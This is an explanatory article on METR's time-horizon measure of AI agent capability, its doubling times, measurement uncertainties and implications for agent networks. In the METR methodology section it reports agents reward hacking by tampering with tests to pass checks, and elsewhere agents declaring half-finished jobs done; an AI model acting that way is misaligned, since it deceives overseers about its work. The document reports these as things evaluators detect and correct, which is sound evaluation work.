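# How fast AI agents are improving, and what a tenfold gain would mean for networks of agents

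## What AI agents, time horizons and agent networks are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or other software. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and the same kind of program runs behind a chatbot. While a chatbot can explain how to repair a faulty spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, change a formula, check the result and change the formula again. Agents can also send messages, place orders and hand work to other agents. An agent network is a set of agents that deal with one another in these ways.

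The best-known way to compare agents is by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced this measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with METR, put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise in a year.

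### How an agent works

A language model cannot run a program or open a file by itself. It needs a scaffold (or "harness"), which is ordinary software that lets the model call tools, keep notes and continue from step to step.

For example, the owner of an online shop might ask an agent to find out why the checkout page rejects postcodes with a space in them, and to fix it. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of tools for searching the shop's code, editing files and running automatic tests. The model produces a line of text in an agreed format that amounts to "search the code for the word postcode". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then requests one of the files found, which contains a rule that allows only letters and digits. The model writes a new rule, and the scaffold saves it and runs the tests. One test fails because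 the new rule also accepts an empty box. The scaffold passes the error message back to the model, which produces a corrected rule, and the tests pass. The model then writes a short message to the owner instead of another tool request, so the scaffold stops the loop.

Longer jobs use the same loop with more turns, and every extra turn is another chance to go wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describes typical failures, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting away from the goal. Memory is part of the problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the scaffold may have to summarise or drop the record of earlier steps, and dropped details are lost unless it stored them elsewhere. A bigger text limit does not fully solve this, since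 a model that can take in a whole book may still start each new session with no record of the last one.

The scaffold affects how well an agent does, so a model's score reflects both the model and the scaffold it was tested in. According to Chen and colleagues, papers in the field repeatedly find that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, though how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold remains an open question. METR saw a mild version of the effect when it moved its tests from one software system to another. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, compares five models on the same tasks in both systems, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one.

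### What the time horizon measures

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, or would take by an expert's estimate, rather than by the number of steps, which varies with the tools available. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the 50% rate in its definition. METR estimates an agent's time horizon from its results on a large set of tasks of known length. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

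An agent's success rate of about 50% at its time horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, rather than an even chance on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

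A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours before it breaks down. METR reports that when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they type code faster but largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial, and they look fewer things up. An agent might well finish a task that takes a person two hours in half an hour.

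An agent can also run all night without showing that it has a long time horizon, if it spends the night doing many small jobs in a row. METR's example is a thousand maths problems that would each take a person an hour. Solving them all counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to the others. A long task in the relevant sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A note on the measure's limits by one of its main authors, published by METR (2026) in January, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work that has to be done in order, that an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success.

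METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average but are new to each task. Someone who already knows the project would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of a new employee's or a freelancer's time. These are working hours, of which there are about 167 in a month. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January note puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

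### Agent teams and open agent networks

Agent networks differ most in whom the agents work for. In an agent team, all the agents work for one owner towards one goal. In an open agent network, they act for different owners, whose interests may conflict.

Suppose a company wants a new online shop, a job that would take one programmer a month. It could give the whole job to a single agent, or to a team in which a coordinator agent divides the work, a second agent builds the checkout, a third builds the page where staff manage the stock, and the coordinator then checks that the parts fit together. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that an hour spent on one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among agents, because the right next action depends on everything that came before it. A month's work is much easier to divide, she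 writes, and a project of several years nearly always should be divided.

Cotra argues that if large projects are bundles of smaller tasks, agents that can reliably do tasks of, say, 80 hours could make steady progress on projects of any size, with manager agents assigning the pieces and keeping records. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project gain a lot from an informal sense of the whole that no list of assignments captures. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that sense might itself take two months, so the coordinating agent would need a two-month horizon. She thinks the approach might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheaper than people and can be given far more paperwork, but she is unsure how far it will go. Her argument is based on how human projects go, and the 80-hour and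 two-month figures are illustrations.

Once the shop is trading, it can take part in an open agent network. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop in which one agent watches the stock database. When a product runs low, that agent notifies a second one, which places an order with the agents of outside suppliers. The shop's two agents are a team, but the suppliers' agents work for the suppliers, who presumably want a higher price than the shop wants to pay. The shop can't give those agents instructions or inspect their records. The ordering agent belongs to both the shop's team and the open network.

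Agents of this second kind might shop, sell and bargain for people across the whole economy. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe what could go wrong. Nobody can write down everything they want from a purchase, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing even when every seller is honest. Hadfield and Koh trace another problem to an old result about delegation, which is that you can get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for one than you are. People can only take this so far with human negotiators, but the owners on both sides could in theory give their AI agents any preferences they like. If both choose very stubborn agents, they may miss deals that would have left them both better off. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility for economists to study. The problem doesn't arise inside a team, where a single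 owner sets every agent's goal.

Two shared standards make it easier to connect agents built by different companies. The Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had to write for each data source. The Agent2Agent protocol links agents to each other. Google says it lets them exchange information and delegate work as equals without giving one another access to their memory or tools. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, other agents read the card before they decide whether to send it work. In IBM's shop, the stock agent reads the database through the Model Context Protocol, and the ordering agent reaches the suppliers through Agent2Agent.

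### What "tenfold" means, and how long it takes

"Agents will be ten times better" could mean at least five things. Agents could handle longer tasks, with a time horizon of twenty hours instead of two. They could be more reliable, which is best read as a tenfold cut in failures, say from one task in ten to one in a hundred, because a success rate of 50% cannot rise tenfold. They could do the same tasks in a tenth of the time, or at a tenth of the cost. Or there could be ten times as many agents.

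None of these guarantees the others. An agent whose time horizon has gone from two hours to twenty still fails about half of the twenty-hour tasks, and METR notes that some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. Making agents faster and cheaper does not enable them to do harder tasks. Extra agents help when there are many separate jobs. They can also help with a single hard job if each makes its own attempt and a quick check shows which attempt worked, but the GPT-5 figures suggest a limit to that. Ten attempts are worth making on the third of tasks where GPT-5's results varied, but there is little reason to expect much from them on the third where it failed every time.

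From here on, a tenfold gain means a tenfold rise in the time horizon, unless the sentence names another quantity. Three doublings multiply the horizon by eight and four multiply it by sixteen, so a tenfold gain takes between three and four doublings, or 3.32 (the base-2 logarithm of 10). The wait for a tenfold gain is therefore 3.32 times the doubling time. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023. The third row of the table uses Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months.

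| Doubling time | What it describes | Time to a tenfold gain | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 (METR) | about 21 months | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 (METR) | about 14 months | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months | Latest estimate, November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | about 12 months | 10 times |

METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days around the middle row's doubling time of 131 days, so a tenfold gain could take about 12 to 18 months. Every row also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, so any date for the next tenfold gain is an extrapolation.

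## How long a task AI agents can complete in timed tests

METR's doubling times come from timed tests, in which agents attempt tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and again in November 2026, when the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

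### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues chose 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands for a computer) out of four file names. These make it possible to measure the earliest models, which fail at almost everything longer. Another 97 tasks take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

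METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On tasks of a minute or more, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time. If one programmer needs 60 minutes and another needs 135, METR multiplies the two times and takes the square root, which gives 90 minutes. The ordinary average would be 97.5 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable one.

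To test an agent, METR combines a model with a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent on every test task about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times now. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a number, such as how much faster a piece of code runs, METR sets the pass mark at the level that people reached. Agents sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

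METR then has a record for each agent of which tasks it completed and how long each one takes a person. It fits a logistic curve to this record. The curve is S-shaped, and runs from almost certain success on very short tasks down to almost certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's record. When a task is exactly as long as the agent's time horizon, x is zero and the formula gives a success probability of one half.

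Suppose the curve that best fits an agent's results has a time horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86. For an eight-hour task (480 minutes), log 120 − log 480 is −1.386, using natural logarithms. That makes x equal to −1.19, and the predicted success rate is 23%. The same calculation gives 36% for a four-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 64% for a one-hour task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, which requires x to be 1.386. Dividing by 0.86 gives 1.61, so log t must be 1.61 less than log 120, which makes t about 24 minutes.

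A gap of that size is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% time horizons, and that the two grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable. If 2% of tasks have a broken scoring program, no agent can show a 99% success rate.

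Finally, to measure how fast time horizons are growing, METR plots the logarithm of the best models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, which means a constant doubling time. In METR's January 2026 results, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold rise, or about 6.5 doublings in 986 days, which is one every 151 days. METR's line also includes the models released between those two, and gives a doubling time of 131 days. METR tested other growth patterns on the models released up to March 2025, including growth by a fixed amount each year, and they fitted much worse than a constant doubling time.

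METR calculates an interval around each result by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and runs. The intervals for single models are wide because tasks that take a person the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. If a set happens to contain easy tasks, every agent's time horizon will be too long. This raises the trend line without changing its slope much, so Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) supports their view in a re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which could not change the doubling time by more than 10%. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some tenfold gains are much easier than others.

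### The first results

In the 2025 paper, the time horizon rises from two seconds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. The doubling time is 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. o3's result was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which Kwa and colleagues took as a possible sign that growth had sped up since 2024.

In a review of failed runs, 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable because o1 completed more of the tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

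METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether this affected the trend. They scored the tasks of a minute or more on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is stronger evidence for the doubling time than for any single time horizon. A program could score even the messiest of these tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say that growth could be slower across the full range of software engineering work.

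A second check used a small number of real tasks from METR's own code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long on them as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer as little as seven to 24 minutes.

The third check applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the human times in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the faster growth. These times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, and they may be too short for the easier repairs. That would understate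 the time horizons of weaker models, which can do only the easier repairs, and make growth look faster than it was.

### More tasks in January 2026

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a task was too easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

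The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of the trend line did not change. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both sets of tasks, which suggests that growth has sped up. The 89-day figure is the least reliable, because it is based on the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it.

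Most of the fall in the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131, came from new estimates for models METR had already tested. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth without any change in the agents.

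| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
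| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, on the new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 are METR's January 2026 estimates, and the figures for Opus 4.6 are those Cotra gave in March. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, so the table doesn't show whether o3 was really better than Opus 4. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

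### Why the longest time horizons were hard to measure

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a bit less than half of the 12-hour estimate to more than five times the estimate. It is lopsided because METR was running out of tasks that the best agents failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the larger set had only 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times above eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

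To place the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the few it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%. Some of METR's 10,000 resamples will by chance leave out several of those failed tasks, and in these the curve crosses 50% only at a very long task length. Leaving out easy tasks has less effect because there are so many of them. The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 had already helped with this problem, lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

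Technical choices also matter more when there are few hard tasks. METR first put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the curve fitting that limits extreme results. Two days later, Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

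The human times for the longest tasks were also poorly supported, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. In the 2025 paper, only about half of people's attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. At that rate, one successful timing of a 30-hour task could take 60 hours of an expert's time. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's tests, writes that even the incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect.

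Errors in the estimated times can also bias the doubling time. An error that affects every task equally shifts all the time horizons without changing how fast they double. But METR timed people on most of the short tasks and only estimated times for most of the long ones. Older models' time horizons depend on the short tasks and the newest models' on the long ones, so if the estimates for long tasks are too high, only the newest models look better than they are, and growth looks too fast. If the estimates are too low, growth looks too slow.

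### Harder tasks in November 2026

The update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that METR estimates take people far longer than those in the original set. It also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks in the original set. The best agents again face tasks they often fail, so METR can place the 50% point within the range of its results instead of extrapolating beyond it. The new tasks do less to address the shortage of human timings, because their lengths are estimates.

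On the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They also found that agents usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. These tasks are verifiable, meaning a program can check the result quickly.

The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, shows that fast growth continues on tasks long enough to measure it. It doesn't show that growth has sped up again since January, because 110 days is between the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models since 2024.

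The increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to the new figure of 27 hours in November is only a little over one doubling, while a doubling time of 3.6 months implies two and a half over those nine months. Working back from 27 hours at that rate gives a time horizon of just under five hours in February, slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, the new tasks may be harder for agents than their human times suggest, or growth since February may have been slower than the overall trend. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other is a poor way to estimate growth.

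### Tests of judgment

AI companies have made models much better at coding and maths through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the approaches that score well. This works best when a program can do the scoring, and is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A time horizon measured on verifiable tasks might therefore overstate how well agents do at other work. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones.

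METR's November update included two tests of judgment, both relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). METR (2026) had used that dataset for one of five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before Anthropic released the model.

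Each item in the collection has a short text that defends a position and a critique that attacks it. The topics include ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Nobody knows the right answer to most philosophical questions, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can still agree on whether an objection is good, especially if they can see the exact text it attacks. They rated 951 critiques by hand, from 0 to 1, on how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is beside the point, whether it sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall. Rating a short item took five to 15 minutes.

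One argument in the collection claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a duty to marry Madeline, and that everything she believes is true. It concludes that Bertie has that duty. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim disguised as a factual one, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then anyone she thinks has a duty really does have one. The same raters gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

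Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole collection, had given it 0 for both. This was one of the model's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues call it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They found models that were stronger in general did better at the task. Letting a model reason at length before answering usually made no difference, although this has helped a lot in maths and coding.

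Researchers score a model by how far its ratings are from the human ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the collection with 763 critiques, gives the weights for one such score. Half of the score comes from the error in the overall rating, a fifth from the error in centrality multiplied by strength, a tenth each from clarity and correctness, and a twentieth each from the other two ratings. A perfect match scores 0 and the worst possible result is 1. On the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, the errors in strength and correctness alone would add 0.28 to Opus 4's score.

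Several people rated some of the same critiques, so people can be compared with the models. Their scores don't match perfectly, but they can come close. Four people gave overall scores of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 to one critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like.

The score could understate or overstate a model's judgment. It treats one person's ratings as correct, so a model with sound but different judgment would lose points. Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques written by AI models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model could therefore get many of the ratings right just by recognising the style.

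The other test asked models to design new evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. METR's researchers, whose job is to design evaluations, scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

Agents are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design could presumably clear that bar and still not be one METR wanted to use. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks that can't be checked quickly.

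## What a tenfold longer time horizon means

Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent has to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. An agent that completes half of all day-long tasks may reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of a few minutes.

### Why some tenfold gains are easier than others

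METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's human time makes the task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used a method familiar from school exams, which works out how hard each question is and how able each pupil is from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the pupils and the tasks are the questions. The success rate follows the same S-shaped formula as METR's, but with

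x = a − β × d

where a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and β is again the slope. Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a single curve, shared by all 26 models, that converts a task's human time into its expected difficulty. The curve can bend but cannot slope downwards. Individual tasks lie above or below it.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. A typical 25-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an agent than a typical 3-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

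To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the models' success on them from the rest. The bent curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, was already past the flat stretch in February 2025, so easy tenfold gains can't explain the fast growth since then.

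Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports METR's trend line. When they plotted each model's ability instead of its time horizon, and rescaled the numbers to fit the same chart, the results almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. METR's straight-line method seems to have measured ability and expressed it in minutes. If so, a tenfold rise in METR's published figures is about the same gain in ability wherever it starts, even though the minutes are somewhat wrong for the models in the flat stretch.

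This may not continue. The tasks in this analysis take people 30 hours at most, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than a day. The curve could flatten again or become much steeper. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, so the next tenfold gain would bring it to as much as 270 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. Almost all of that gain lies beyond the range Nguyen and Fithian could check.

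### How wrong the human times could be

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times used to calculate it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a METR task that its author wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data list a human time of 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are the most likely to have been overestimated, which would make the newest models' time horizons too long. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to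 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the method very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

In the re-analysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for the failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. This is similar in size to METR's noise correction, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

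The re-analysis also carries the uncertainty in each human time through to the final results, whereas METR treats the times as exact. This makes the intervals around the time horizons 14% wider. If the human times are all too long or all too short, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

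ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that could change the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. The engineers' times on hard tasks would then be too short compared with those on easy tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to settle this.

### How fewer mistakes become longer tasks

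A simple calculation shows why task length might grow exponentially at all. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a success rate q and taking logarithms gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − e)

With an error rate of 1% per step, ln(1 − e) is −0.01005. For a 50% success rate, ln q is −0.693, and dividing this by −0.01005 gives 69 steps. For an 80% success rate, ln q is −0.223, which gives 22 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% allows about ten times as many steps at either success rate.

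| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | none |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. On a test of single steps, an agent that improves from 90% correct to 99% and then to 99.9% gains nine points and then less than one, but the length of the tasks it can complete grows about tenfold both times.

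For this growth to be exponential, the error rate has to fall by the same factor every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that. Error typically follows a power law in the amount of computing used for training, so multiplying that amount by some fixed number always halves the error. AI companies have increased their computing power exponentially, so errors should halve, and task length should double, at the same regular intervals.

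This argument explains the shape of the growth better than its speed. Using a standard estimate of how models improve with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then require compute to grow 90-fold in that time, or about three-million-fold in a year, which is more than anyone could buy. They count better algorithms and data as extra compute, but those would have to improve absurdly fast to make up the difference. Other things, such as reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, presumably account for much of the fall in errors.

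Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applies the same idea to minutes instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. His model doesn't require a definition of a step, since an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Halving the failure rate also doubles the time horizon at every success rate, which explains why METR found almost the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success.

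The benefit of a tenfold gain depends on what the agent's owner wants. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time. If its half-life grows tenfold, the half-life model predicts that it will complete the same task 93% of the time, and 99.3% of the time after another tenfold gain. Fogelson and colleagues compare two programmers. One checks the agent's code after every few hours of work and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. This programmer will eventually notice little difference between the best agent and a much cheaper one, because neither can do better than 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and keeps benefiting from a better agent.

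### Whether mistakes really work like that

The formula assumes a constant error rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 runs, tests this assumption for 36 pairings of an AI model with a type of task. In 28 of them, success fell with task length roughly as a constant error rate predicts. In the other eight, it dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. An agent whose success drops this suddenly would have nearly equal 50% and 99% time horizons. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

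A model's error rate can rise during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that, but accuracy instead fell as the run went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, so one error made the next more likely.

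Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. The assumption of a constant error rate may therefore fit recent agents better than older ones, at least on simple arithmetic where the model is told exactly what to do. In a version of the test where the model had to process many words in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, 432.

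An agent can also do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* with chains of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The 24-step task was identical to the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Putting the error rate from short tasks into the formula would have overestimated how long a task these models could complete. But both models are small, and in real tasks an agent doesn't usually get all the material at the start.

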